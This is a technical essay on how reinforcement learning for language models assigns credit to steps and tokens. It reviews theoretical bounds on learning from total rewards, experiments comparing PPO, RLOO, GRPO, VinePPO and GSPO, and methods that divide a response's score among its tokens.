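Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, study a learner with a fixed collection of trajectories, each labelled only with its total reward. Their method searches a set of candidate rules for the one whose step rewards add up most closely to the observed totals. It then gives these estimated rewards to an ordinary algorithm that expects a reward at every step. If totals lie between 0 and 1, the error in predicting a policy's average score is at most on the order of

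H^(3/2) × √(C × log(N/δ) / n),

where n is the number of trajectories, N is the number of candidate rules and δ is the accepted probability of failure. C measures coverage, meaning how well the data represent the choices of the policy in question. For a given error, the number of trajectories grows with the cube of the length, so doubling the length requires up to eight times as much data. That is expensive, but much better than exponential growth, in which each additional step would multiply the cost.

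The guarantee assumes that the score is a sum of step rewards, that the correct rule is among the candidates, and that C is reasonably small. C is the largest ratio between how often the new policy makes a choice in a given situation and how often the old policy, which collected the data, makes the same choice.

Suppose people fill in a form with 20 yes-or-no boxes at random, and the right answer to each box does not depend on the others. Each correct choice appears in half of the forms, so C is 2 for a policy that always answers correctly. A completely correct form appears only about once in a million (2²⁰). Many earlier analyses depended on the figure for the whole form, but Jia and colleagues prove that the figure for individual choices is enough.

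This is surprising because a rule could give an opening too much credit and an ending too little, and still get the total right. But suppose two openings, A and B, lead to the same situation, which has two possible endings, C and D. If the totals are right for all four combinations, the error in A must cancel the error in C and also the error in D. The errors in C and D are therefore equal, and by the same reasoning so are the errors in A and B. The rule may have moved some credit from the endings to the openings, but it moved the same amount in every trajectory that passes through this situation, so it still ranks policies correctly.

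Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, study trajectories of H steps in which each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, so totals range from 0 to H. They show that a learner with good coverage who sees only the total needs on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories to get within ε of the best policy's average total, and that no method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. When the learner sees every step's reward, the known lower bound is on the order of H³/ε². Seeing only the total therefore increases the data needed by a factor of H, or the error by a factor of √H for the same amount of data.

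If ε is 10% of the maximum total, these formulas become 100H² and 100H. Leaving out constants, 20 steps then require 40,000 trajectories with totals or 2,000 with step rewards. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis on trustworthy AI systems, estimates a smaller reduction for the related task of training a checker to verify chains of reasoning. It estimates that labeling each step reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of about 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100.

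Noise can account for much of the extra data needed to learn from totals alone. In the theory, labels need only be right on average, so a form that deserves 10 out of 20 could get 0 half the time and 20 the other half. If totals were exact, 21 well-chosen forms would be enough to find all 21 unknowns, which are a starting value and the effect of changing each of the 20 boxes. Human judgements fall somewhere between these two cases, since raters often disagree.

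Both papers extend their results to comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model, where the learner sees only which of two trajectories people preferred. For comparisons, Jia and colleagues' bound includes a factor of e^(2V), where V is the range of possible scores. Large gaps in score are hard to measure because nearly everyone makes the same choice. People prefer the better response 99.3% of the time when the gap is 5 and 99.8% when it is 6.

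### When every step has to succeed

The number of attempts needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps when the score is not a sum of step rewards. Ren and Xie consider tasks that score 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise, so the score is the product of the step rewards. Such a task resembles a lock with 20 two-position switches. Someone who sets the switches at random opens the lock about once in a million attempts, and all failures look the same, whether 19 switches were right or none. With feedback on each switch, a single attempt would reveal the whole combination.

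Ren and Xie prove that no method can avoid this problem in general. Their bound implies that a learner needs more than 262,000 random attempts at a 20-step task to get within 12.5 percentage points of the best policy's success rate. Each extra step doubles that number, even though C is at most 2.

The coefficient κ measures the lost information. For each pair of candidate rules, a ratio is calculated by adding up the average squared differences between their step rewards and dividing by the average squared difference between the scores they predict. κ is the largest of these ratios. A high κ means that two rules can disagree strongly about the steps while predicting almost the same scores, and the data needed to recover the step rewards grow in proportion to κ. In the lock example with H steps, κ is at least H × 2^(H−1), which is more than 10 million for 20 steps.

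Mathematical proofs and computer programs are often all-or-nothing in this way. But a trained language model does not choose its steps at random. If it gets each of 20 steps right 90% of the time, it completes the task in 12% of attempts, which is often enough to learn from.

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, describes a related problem with adding up step scores on such tasks. A model that gets each of 100 steps right 99% of the time averages 99 correct steps, but gets all 100 right only 37% of the time. Training that maximises the sum can therefore produce reasoning in which most steps are correct but the argument as a whole is invalid.

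Other scoring rules also hide how individual steps went. Ren and Xie describe a task of up to ten steps that ends early if a step's reward is zero or below. Step rewards of 1, 1 and −1 give a total of 1, and so do ten rewards of 0.1. An agent that made fast progress and then deleted the wrong file could get the same score as one that worked slowly without mistakes.

Even on short tasks, learning from only the total reward can take exponentially more data than learning from step rewards. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that gathers its own data by trying out policies. When the environment allows good coverage, learning from totals takes only about H times as much data as learning from step rewards. But they also construct a two-step task whose rewards depend on d hidden numbers. In that task, the data needed grow roughly with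 d² when the learner gets a reward for each step, but exponentially with d when it gets only the total.

Their method for the easier cases learns the reward rule and the value function together. They show that fitting a reward model first and then exploring with it can keep the learner from ever collecting the data that would correct its mistakes. RLHF also fits its reward model first, but it starts from a capable model and can collect new judgements between rounds, so this worst case may be rare in practice.

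### Is a preference score a sum?

Some reward models assume that a response's score is the sum of the scores of its parts. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes dividing a response into segments, scoring each one and adding up the scores. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) describes a method that scores each token and fits the sum of these rewards to people's comparisons of whole responses.

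In one sense the assumption is always true, because a sum can represent any score if each token's contribution may depend on all the text before it. Token advantages always add up to the advantage of the whole response, as in the egg example. In "The mushroom is not safe", "not" contributes 0.15 and "safe" another 0.10. Putting the whole score on the last token would also give the correct sum.

But contributions defined this way may not carry over to other responses. A learner can't infer the value of "safe" elsewhere from its value after "not". If each word had a fixed contribution, a learner could combine evidence from many responses, but the contributions of "not" and "safe" would then not add up to the score for "not safe". Jia and colleagues' result is useful only if contributions add up and different trajectories pass through the same situations.

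The second condition is hard to meet for text. The state is everything written so far, so two different openings never lead to the same state, and the argument about openings A and B does not apply. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that when each token is an action, their coverage measure essentially becomes coverage of whole responses. In the form example, if the state included all previous answers, C would rise from 2 to about a million. So their theorem does not show that language models need little extra data to learn from a single score.

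A neural network can partly make up for this by treating similar texts alike. Emadi compares "Therefore x = 5" with "Thus we conclude x equals 5", which make the same claim in different tokens. If a score depends mainly on meaning, evidence about one wording applies to the other. The theorems build this in by assuming that the correct reward rule is among the candidates. Whether a real reward model comes close to such a rule is an empirical question.

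Tokens may also be the wrong unit for assigning reward. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) shows a token-level reward model that gave high rewards to only part of words such as "meditation". It also rewarded tokens in a repeated sentence. These examples are hand-picked, but a reader can't judge the quality of a word fragment on its own. Sentences are easier to judge, although they also depend on each other. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) argues that sentences often play complementary roles in an argument, and that dividing the reward unevenly among them can suppress essential ones.

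### How well do language models cover good responses?

Coverage of whole responses can be extremely poor. Suppose the desired policy gives every token of a 500-token response a probability of 0.9, and the reference model gives each one 0.8. The desired policy is then about 4 × 10²⁵ times as likely as the reference model to write that response.

The KL penalty limits this ratio for the policy that RLHF aims for. That policy weights each response by e^(score/β), so if scores are between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, no response of any length can become more than about 22,000 times as likely as before. If β is 0.01, the limit is about 10⁴³, which is too large to be useful.

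When a checker marks answers as right or wrong, the model's current success rate matters more than the length of its responses. A model that is right 10% of the time can become right every time by making each correct response ten times as likely. This holds whether the responses have 50 tokens or 50,000, but longer tasks often have lower success rates.

In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) measure this kind of coverage by drawing good responses from a target distribution and checking how often the model is at least N times less likely than the target to write them. They prove that best-of-N sampling can match the target if and only if this frequency is low. In their experiments on finding paths through graphs, the KL divergence from the training data grew in proportion to response length, but coverage did not get worse. Pretraining can therefore provide good coverage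 of long responses, at least when the training data contain good examples.

One score per response can teach a model very little if the model almost never produces a good response to begin with. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained to produce a particular quotation failed to learn it if they gave it almost no probability at the start. On a competition mathematics problem, a model that had first seen a correct derivation reached about 85% accuracy with reinforcement learning, while the unmodified model stalled near 10%.

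Even with good coverage, early steps can be hard to evaluate. Emadi models reasoning as a chain in which each later step makes it harder to tell a good earlier step from a bad one. If a fraction η of the statistical difference remains after each step, the number of outcomes needed to detect it grows as (1/η)^k, where k is the number of steps still to come. With η at 0.9 and a modest initial difference, a million outcomes are enough to evaluate steps up to about 110 places before the end. Doubling the data extends this by fewer than seven steps. With η at 0.7, the same million outcomes are enough for only about 32 steps.

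This result does not conflict with Jia and colleagues', because coverage in Emadi's setting gets exponentially worse with length. It also matters less than it first appears to, because a difference that fades before the end has little effect on the final score, so the step deserves little credit. In the 110-step case, if the task succeeds about half the time, the choice at that step changes the chance of success by only about 0.05 percentage points. The result also depends on the assumption that differences always fade. An early choice that fixes the rest of the response, such as which method to use for a proof, can keep its full effect to the end, which makes it much easier to detect from outcomes.

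## Does training need a score for each token?

Training can improve a model without a score for each token. REINFORCE, RLOO and GRPO give every token in a response the same advantage, and on average this moves the policy toward higher scores. Accurate scores for parts of a response can make training faster, and in some experiments they lead to a better model. Training with inaccurate scores for the parts can produce a worse model than training with only one score per response.

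### Why the pushes on irrelevant tokens cancel

Suppose a policy writes 200-token responses, choosing between two equally likely tokens at each position. A response scores 1 if the policy chooses the right token at one particular position and 0 if it doesn't. With a baseline of 0.5, every token in a response gets an advantage of 0.5 if the response scores 1 and −0.5 if it scores 0.

If a single number controls the choice at each position, as in the earlier example with two responses, every push is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. At the position that matters, a response with the right token pushes the choice towards that token, and a response with the wrong token pushes it away from the wrong one, so both move it by 0.25 in the right direction. At any other position, the choice is unrelated to the score, so half of the pushes favor one token and half favor the other, and they average to zero.

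After 100 responses, the pushes at the position that matters add up to 25. A typical irrelevant position has drifted by about 2.5 either way, but the combined drift of all 199 irrelevant positions (the square root of the sum of the squares) is about 35, more than the useful 25. The two are equal after 199 responses, and the drift falls to a tenth of the useful total only after about 20,000. A correct score for each token would have given a push of 0.25 at the position that matters and zero at every other position from the first response.

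The drift is harmless in this example because the other tokens do not affect the score. In a real model, all positions share the same weights, so random updates to irrelevant tokens also disturb the relevant ones. These updates also move the policy away from the reference model without raising the score.

### A proof for unknown token rewards

The same reasoning works when many tokens contribute to the score. He, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, assume that each token has a true reward that nobody knows, and that the response's score is the sum of these rewards:

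R = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ.

If the trainer knew the reward for each token, the standard update would multiply the gradient for token t by rₜ + … + rₙ, the sum of the rewards from that token onwards, because a token cannot affect what came before it. A trainer who knows only the total score, R, multiplies the gradient by R. The difference is r₁ + … + rₜ₋₁, which the earlier text has already fixed when the model chooses token t, so it acts as a baseline and does not change the average update.

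In the correct but rude reply to the egg question, the answer contributes 1 to the score and the remark contributes −3. A trainer who knew both numbers would multiply the gradients for the remark's tokens by −3, but one who knows only the total multiplies them by −2. The extra 1 comes from the answer, which the model had already written before the remark, and would be the same whatever the model wrote next.

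Any score can be written as a sum of token rewards, but the theorem applies only when those rewards add up to the score used in training. Suppose a person marks down a faulty derivation that happens to reach the right answer, while an automatic checker gives the answer full marks. The person's step scores and the checker's score define different goals, so the theorem does not justify training on one in place of the other.

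The theorem also concerns only the average update. The exact formula uses the average score over all the ways a response might continue from each token, whereas RLOO and GRPO use the score of the one response that contains the token. He and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves "an apparent margin of error". RLOO and GRPO also use the same baseline at every position. Suppose a prompt has a success rate of 50%, but halfway through one response the chance of success has risen to 90%. If the response succeeds, every later token gets an advantage of 0.5, although together those tokens raised the chance of success by only 0.1.

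For this reason, and despite the paper's title, He and colleagues expect a well-trained PPO to do better than RLOO and GRPO. They base this on theory alone.

### Simple methods against PPO

The best-known experiments on this question point the other way. They date from 2024 and used models that are weak by today's standards. Ahmadian and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B to summarise Reddit posts, and trained both Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B to reply in dialogues. GPT-4 then compared the results with the summaries or preferred replies in the original datasets. The first three columns of numbers show how often the trained model won, in percent, and the last shows the average length of Llama's replies:

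| Method | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) | Tokens per reply (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 | 60.6 |
| REINFORCE with a running-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 | 47.2 |
| Policy gradient with a value function as baseline | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 | 39.1 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 | 16.5 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 | 104.4 |

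Comparing the second and third rows is the cleanest way to check whether the trainer needs to model unfinished text. REINFORCE, in the second row, treats the whole response as one action. The method in the third row treats each token as an action and subtracts a learned value from the final score, which amounts to PPO with λ = 1 and no clipping. REINFORCE did slightly better in all three tests, by 0.3 to 3.0 points.

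PPO did much worse than either, especially with Llama. The value function is a more likely cause than clipping. PPO worked best with λ = 1, the setting that relies least on the value function's predictions, while removing clipping made no meaningful difference.

The comparison may not have been fair to PPO. Its dialogue replies averaged 16.5 tokens, about a quarter of the length of RLOO's. GPT-4 judged which reply was "more helpful", and such short replies rarely have room to help much. On summaries, where brevity is a virtue, PPO trailed RLOO by 10.3 points, compared with 32.1 on dialogue. But GPT-4's judgments don't fully explain the gap. PPO also earned lower scores from the reward model it was trained on, so something had gone wrong in the training itself.

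Tuning may explain PPO's poor results, since the researchers tried three learning rates for RLOO but only two for PPO. He and colleagues reproduce results from another 2024 study, in which PPO beat DPO on the same collection of dialogues, but PPO loses to DPO by 30 points with Llama in the table above. So the experiments are good evidence that a uniform advantage is enough for short replies, but weaker evidence that PPO is a bad method.

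Lambert attributes the appeal of REINFORCE-style methods to their simplicity and to the memory they save by having no value function. The later popularity of uniform advantages therefore doesn't show that a model learns more from them.

### VinePPO: measuring value by sampling

If learned value functions are often wrong about individual tokens, a method that ignores them can match PPO even though accurate values would help. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) tested this by replacing PPO's value function and nothing else.

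The method feeds an unfinished solution back into the policy, samples nine ways of finishing it, and takes their average final score as the value of the unfinished solution. It does this at the start and end of each reasoning step. If three of the nine continuations sampled before a step reach the right answer, and six of the nine sampled after it do, the step's advantage is 6/9 − 3/9 ≈ 0.33, and every token in the step gets that advantage. The estimate is right on average with any number of continuations, but noisier with fewer. The policy does not train on the continuations.

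Most steps made little or no difference. In one solution to a problem about a parabola, the two steps that completed the square had advantages of 0.2 and 0.5, and the other six had zero. The estimates can also mislead. In a problem about adding fractions, two routine steps had advantages of −0.3 and 0.4, but with only nine continuations, chance alone can produce differences of that size.

The researchers also tested how accurate PPO's value functions were. They sampled 256 continuations from each step to get a close estimate of its true value. The value functions appeared accurate by the usual measure, with predictions that accounted for 70–90% of the variation in the true values. But a value function can score well on this measure by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones, even if it can't distinguish a good next step from a bad one.

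A more direct test compared five possible next steps from the same point in a solution. For most of training, the value function of a 7-billion-parameter model picked the best step about as often as random guessing would. Its errors also grew towards the end of a solution, while those of the sampling method shrank. The researchers suspect that the value function had memorised the openings of solutions, which resemble one another, and could not generalise to the more varied text that followed.

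VinePPO reached higher accuracy than PPO, RLOO and GRPO on both school and competition mathematics, with models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. The gap was wider on the harder competition problems. On those problems, each training step for the larger model took 583 seconds with VinePPO and 312 with PPO. But VinePPO needed 2.8 times fewer steps to match PPO's best accuracy, so it matched it in about two-thirds of the time. With the smaller model, VinePPO needed about a third of PPO's time. VinePPO also reached higher accuracy at the same KL divergence, as one would expect if it made fewer unnecessary changes to the probabilities of irrelevant tokens.

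The comparison with PPO is convincing because Kazemnejad and colleagues tuned PPO extensively and then reused its settings for VinePPO. The comparison with RLOO and GRPO is less convincing because those methods started from PPO's settings and the researchers adjusted only the strength of the KL penalty. Every method trained on 64 responses per question, but VinePPO also generated continuations in addition to these. The detailed timings cover only PPO, so they do not show whether GRPO could have matched VinePPO by using the same extra computation for more responses.

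The two groups' findings conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Kazemnejad and colleagues also found that PPO worked best with λ = 1. In both sets of experiments, training worked better when it relied less on a learned value function's predictions. VinePPO also found that accurate values are useful.

### Dividing a score or adding information

Experiments with more detailed scores often change two things at once. The scores specify where in the response the reward belongs, and they add judgements that a single score did not contain. He and colleagues suspect that the added judgements explain most of the gains, but say that only further experiments can settle this.

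*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reports one experiment of each kind. The first divided an existing score. It trained a version of GPT-2 to write less toxic text, using scores from a widely used toxicity detector. In one run, the model received a single reward at the end, equal to 1 minus the toxicity of the whole text. In the other, the reward for each sentence was the drop in toxicity it caused. If toxicity were 0.1 after the first sentence, 0.7 after the second and 0.6 after the third, the rewards would be −0.1, −0.6 and +0.1. They add up to −0.6, while the single reward would be 0.4. The sum is always 1 less than the single reward, whatever the text.

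The two runs therefore had the same goal and the same source of judgements. The toxicity of the most toxic of four continuations for each prompt averaged 0.192 before training, 0.130 after training with one reward per response and 0.081 after training with a reward for each sentence. Toxicity also fell faster with sentence rewards, and the text was more fluent. So knowing where the toxic text is can help by itself. This was a favourable case, though, because a detector can recognise an insult as soon as the model has written it, while the usefulness or correctness of an answer may not be clear until the end.

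The second experiment added information by having people mark the irrelevant passages and false statements in answers to factual questions and note what was missing. Three reward models learned to predict these judgements for phrases, sentences and whole answers. For comparison, the same people ranked four answers to each question. Both tasks took about six minutes per question. The annotators often disagreed about exactly where an error began and ended, but agreed reasonably well about whether a given sentence contained one.

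Training on the marked errors produced fewer factual mistakes and more complete answers than training on the rankings. Overall, on the 200 questions tested, people preferred the answers from training on marked errors in 61 cases (30.5%) and those from training on rankings in 49 (24.5%), with the rest tied. That gap could easily be chance. The reward model trained on rankings also predicted people's choices with only 57.2% accuracy, so part of the advantage may have come from using a more accurate reward model, regardless of where in the answer it placed the reward.

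### Labels for each step of a solution

For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI had people judge about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems. The labelers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral and, in nearly all the data, stopped at the first mistake. A reward model based on GPT-4 learned to predict these labels, and another learned to predict only whether each solution reached the right answer.

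The researchers tested each reward model on questions from recent science and mathematics exams, having it choose the best of 100 solutions per question. The model trained on steps picked a correct solution for 72.9% of the questions, and the model trained on final answers did so for 63.8%. The most common answer was correct for 61.3%. On 500 competition problems, the model trained on steps had more solutions to choose from and picked a correct one for 78.2%.

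The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so the researchers also ran a controlled test with smaller models. The large reward model replaced the human labellers and labelled the same solutions either step by step or with one verdict each. The step labels worked better at every amount of data. Both kinds of label give the same information about a correct solution, but step labels also show where the first mistake is in a wrong one. Lightman and colleagues argue that this matters most on hard problems, where nearly every solution contains an error and a verdict of "wrong" therefore gives little information.

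This is strong evidence for more detailed human judgements, but the experiment did not use them for reinforcement learning. The reward model estimated the probability that each step was correct, then multiplied these probabilities to give the whole solution one score. The experiment used that score, rather than separate token scores, to choose a solution. A trainer could also use it in RLOO or GRPO, so detailed labels can improve training even if every token still gets the same advantage.

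An earlier study by Uesato and others found that step labels and final-answer labels led to similar error rates in school mathematics. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference between that result and theirs to scale. In their data, a small number of step labels worked about as well as a large number of final-answer labels, and step labels worked better when both sets were large.

Comparisons can also indicate which part of a response made it better or worse. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had people mark the passages they liked and disliked and explain why. The model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right. Each version and the next formed a training pair that differed mainly in one passage. This worked better than ordinary comparisons of two responses or rewriting the whole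 response at once. Each pair still has only one overall preference, but few differences could explain it.

More detailed rewards do not always work better. In an experiment with summaries, *Text2Grad* (2025) compared a reward for every token with rewards for marked passages, and the token rewards did substantially worse. This fits the earlier point that sentences are easier to judge than single tokens.

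### GSPO: matching the correction to the score

Alibaba's Qwen team makes a different argument for working with whole responses. It concerns importance sampling, which uses probability ratios to correct for training on responses that a slightly older policy generated. GRPO, like PPO, uses a separate ratio for each token.

In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) object that the correction relies on averaging over many samples from the same distribution, whereas GRPO has only one sample from each next-token distribution. The ratios therefore mostly add noise, which builds up over long responses and can make training collapse permanently. They argue that the correction should apply to the whole response because the score does. Their method, GSPO, gives every token in a response the same ratio and clips whole responses instead of single tokens.

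Importance sampling requires the ratio for a whole response to be the product of its token ratios, which can become enormous. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the product is about 21,000. GSPO takes the 1,000th root, which is 1.01. This keeps the ratio manageable, but it is no longer the one that importance sampling requires.

The practical case for GSPO is stronger, especially for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their subnetworks, or experts. In a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, a single update changed about 10% of the experts used for the same response, so the token ratios fluctuated sharply. GRPO needed a workaround that made the new policy reuse the old policy's experts. GSPO trained stably without it. With the same amount of computation, GSPO also did better than GRPO on competition mathematics and programming, even though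 it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens.

That last result suggests that the clipping, not the ratio, may be responsible. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested this by training a Qwen model of the same size using GSPO's clipping, once with the whole-response ratios and once without. The learning curves mostly overlapped.

Switching from GRPO to GSPO loses little information about which tokens helped, because GRPO already gives every token in a response the same advantage, which is the term that assigns credit. The ratio only corrects for an outdated policy. If the trainer makes only one update per batch, all the ratios are 1 and the two methods make the same update. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) still criticises GSPO's shared ratio for obscuring the contributions of individual tokens, and *HISPO* (2026) similarly objects that GSPO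 treats a whole chain of reasoning as one unit. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* also objects that GSPO often needs tight clipping limits, which can slow learning.

Zheng and colleagues also describe a variant of GSPO for conversations with several turns. It keeps the shared ratio but allows a different advantage for each token. The variant is identical to GSPO when all the advantages are equal, as *Glasseek* (2026) also notes. So GSPO's success is not evidence against scoring parts of a response.

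### Short replies and long tasks

A uniform advantage is easiest to justify for summaries and dialogue replies of up to about 100 tokens, because such responses contain few decisions and a batch contains many of them. Ahmadian and colleagues used batches of 512 or 2,048, more than the 199 at which the useful push exceeds the drift in the 200-token example. The toxicity experiment is an exception even though its texts had at most 48 tokens, because the detector could judge each sentence reliably and with little compute.

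For mathematics, VinePPO gives the best evidence that accurate step scores improve training, but its solutions had at most 1,024 tokens. Longer responses require much more sampling. In a solution of ten steps, the average continuation is about half as long as the solution, so nine continuations per step require about 45 times as much text as the solution. With 100 steps, the figure is about 450. To reduce the amount of sampling, He and colleagues propose sampling only at selected positions and estimating the values in between, but they have not tested this. In *SPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues argue that token-by-token PPO is unstable over long chains of reasoning, and instead propose a version that works with whole responses.

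Models such as DeepSeek-R1 show that a uniform advantage can produce large gains even when responses run to tens of thousands of tokens, at least if a program can check the answer. *ACLArena* (2026) also uses a uniform advantage, training agents with GSPO at every stage because it is more stable than GRPO on long tasks, and *Glasseek* builds its training of search agents on the same method. None of this work compares a uniform advantage with accurate scores for each step at such lengths. A shared score should produce the most noise on long tasks, so dividing it well may help most there, but sampling also takes the most compute on those tasks.

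## How can the score be divided among tokens, and does it help?

Several methods split a response's score into a reward for each token. They use information the trainer already has, often inside the reward model, so they need neither VinePPO's extra continuations nor human step labels. If the token rewards add up to the score, the division doesn't change which policy is best, but it can affect how quickly and reliably training approaches that policy, and a bad division can make training worse.

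### Why the best policy stays the same

Suppose a response has the score R, and a method gives its n tokens the rewards r₁ to rₙ, with

r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ = R.

Training maximises the average total reward minus the KL penalty. Each response has the same total reward as before, so each policy has the same average, and the best policy does not change.

A common way to build such a division starts with a function Φ that assigns a number to any text, finished or not. Each token's reward is the change it makes to that number:

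rₜ = Φ(x, y₁, …, yₜ) − Φ(x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

These rewards add up to Φ(x, y) − Φ(x) because the intermediate values cancel. If Φ equals the score for every finished response, the total is R − Φ(x), where Φ(x) depends only on the prompt. Researchers call this potential-based reward shaping, and Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that it doesn't change which policy is best.

A token's update counts only the rewards from that token onwards, which in this formula add up to R − Φ(x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁). This is the score minus a baseline that depends only on the earlier text, so the average update is the same as with the undivided score. The updates are less noisy if Φ predicts the final score well, but can be noisier if it predicts badly.

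This kind of division would not help PPO if its value function were exact. Suppose the trainer uses the egg example's token advantages of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 as token rewards. The expected sum of the remaining rewards is then zero at every point, so the exact value function is also zero, and PPO's surprises are still 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. In practice, value functions are often inaccurate, and a good division leaves them less to learn.

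### Dividing one sentence

Suppose a model reviews a film with the words "Slow but brilliant", and a reward model gives the review a score of 4. To see what the methods do, assume that the reward model also gives these scores when some of the words are missing:

| Words present | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Slow | −3 |
| but | 0 |
| brilliant | 5 |
| Slow but | −2 |
| Slow … brilliant | 3 |
| but brilliant | 5 |
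| Slow but brilliant | 4 |

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced attention-based credit (ABC), which divides the score using the reward model's attention weights. These weights determine how much information the model takes from each token when it calculates the score. ABC averages the weights in the last layer, rescales them to add up to one over the response, and multiplies each by the score. If the score is 4 and the weights are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, the words get 1.2, 0.4 and 2.4. The reward model calculates attention anyway, so the division takes almost no extra computation. But attention weights are never negative, so "Slow" gets a positive reward even though it makes the review less favorable.

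*RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead rewards each token for how much it changes the predicted score. The prediction goes from 0 to −3 after "slow", to −2 after "but" and to 4 after "brilliant", so the three rewards are −3, +1 and +6. The reward model already produces an internal state at every token, so applying its last layer to each state gives the predicted score after every token in a single pass.

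Rashid and colleagues proved that an ordinary reward model's scores for partial responses can be arbitrary. This doesn't change the goal in RED, because any function of the text so far can serve as Φ, but it does affect whether dividing the score among tokens reduces noise.

SCAR uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint result. Each word's share is the average change in the score when that word is added, taken over every possible order of adding the three words. "Slow" lowers the score by 3 when it comes first, by 2 when one other word is already there, and by 1 when both are, so its average over the six orders is −2. The averages for "but" and "brilliant" are 0.5 and 5.5, and the three averages add up to 4.

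The table compares these divisions with the undivided score and an even split:

| Method | Slow | but | brilliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undivided | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Even split | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| ABC | 1.2 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| RED | −3 | 1 | 6 |
| SCAR | −2 | 0.5 | 5.5 |

Exact Shapley values need a score for every combination of words, or about a million scores for 20 words. *SCAR* reduces the number in two ways. It can treat phrases or whole sentences as the units, using a grammatical parser to find the phrases. It also uses Owen values, a variant that groups related units. When computing a unit's value, it adds or removes the other groups only as a whole, so the number of scores grows with the square of the number of units. In an experiment with summaries, 1,000 training steps took 48 GPU hours with single tokens and 7 with phrases. The learning curves were similar, though the researchers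 could run each version only once.

SCAR replaces missing words with blank spaces, so the reward model has to score text with gaps. The method is also unsuitable for a program that checks only the final answer to a mathematics problem, since most of the partial texts would have no answer.

S2T-RLHF, a 2026 method, divides the score first among sentences and then among the tokens in each. To estimate a sentence's influence, it makes up to three altered versions by deleting one word at a time and records how the score changes. A bargaining formula from game theory turns these influences into shares of the score and is meant to keep one sentence from receiving nearly all of it. A small network, trained together with the policy, divides each sentence's share among its tokens.

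The implementation that *S2T-RLHF* describes then uses the shares to reweight the response's advantage:

Aₜ = A × [(1 − λ) + λ × clip(wₜ / w̄)].

A is the advantage of the whole response, wₜ is the token's share, w̄ is the average share, and clip limits extreme values. λ controls the strength of the reweighting and is unrelated to the λ in PPO's advantage estimates. Suppose the review continues "See it soon", the whole response has an advantage of 2, and the first sentence gets 75% of the credit. If the first sentence's words divide that credit in the proportions 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, λ is 0.5 and the clip limit is 2, their advantages are 2.35, 1.45 and 3.0. "Slow" is pushed up more than it would have been without the division. Because the shares can't be negative, training pushes up every token in a good response and pushes down every token in a bad one.

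### When later words change an earlier reward

PPO ignores earlier rewards when it updates a token, because it assumes the token can't affect them. The assumption holds for RED, whose reward for a token depends only on the text up to that token, but not for ABC or SCAR, where a token's share also depends on what comes after it. Their totals are still correct, but the updates can point in the wrong direction.

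Suppose a model has written "not" and chooses between "bad" and "good". The reward model gives "not bad" 2, "not good" −1, "bad" alone −3, "good" alone 3, and "not" alone 0. With two words, the Shapley value of the last one is the average of what it adds to "not" and what it scores alone:

- "bad" gets (2 − 3) / 2 = −0.5.
- "good" gets (−1 + 3) / 2 = 1.

The rest of the credit goes to "not", which gets 2.5 in "not bad" and −2 in "not good". PPO leaves out this credit when it updates the second word, so it favors "good" even though "not good" has the lower score. Adding the earlier rewards back would correct the update, but then both words would get the full total, and the score would no longer be divided.

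ABC can make the same mistake. Suppose "Slow but brilliant" scores 4 with 50% of the attention on the last word, and "Slow but fun" scores 3 with 80% on it. "Brilliant" then gets a reward of 2.0 and "fun" gets 2.4.

Chan and colleagues' proof that ABC preserves the best policy uses a Φ that contains the score and attention weights of the finished response. The proof works if each partial text has only one possible ending, as when the model always picks its most probable token. In training, the model samples its tokens, so the same opening can have many endings and Φ is no longer a function of the text so far. *SCAR* proves that the token rewards add up to the response's score. This is enough to preserve the best policy, but it doesn't show that PPO's updates lead to that policy.

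An even split also makes the KL penalty count far more heavily against the score at the end of a response than at the beginning. In a 50-token response, the last token's reward is only 2% of the score, even if that token decided the score, but the KL penalty still applies to it at full strength.

Reweighting the advantage creates a different bias. Suppose a word has no effect on the score and appears equally often in responses with advantages of +1 and −1. With equal weights, the updates to its probability cancel. If its weight is 2 in the good responses and 1 in the bad ones, training makes the word more common.

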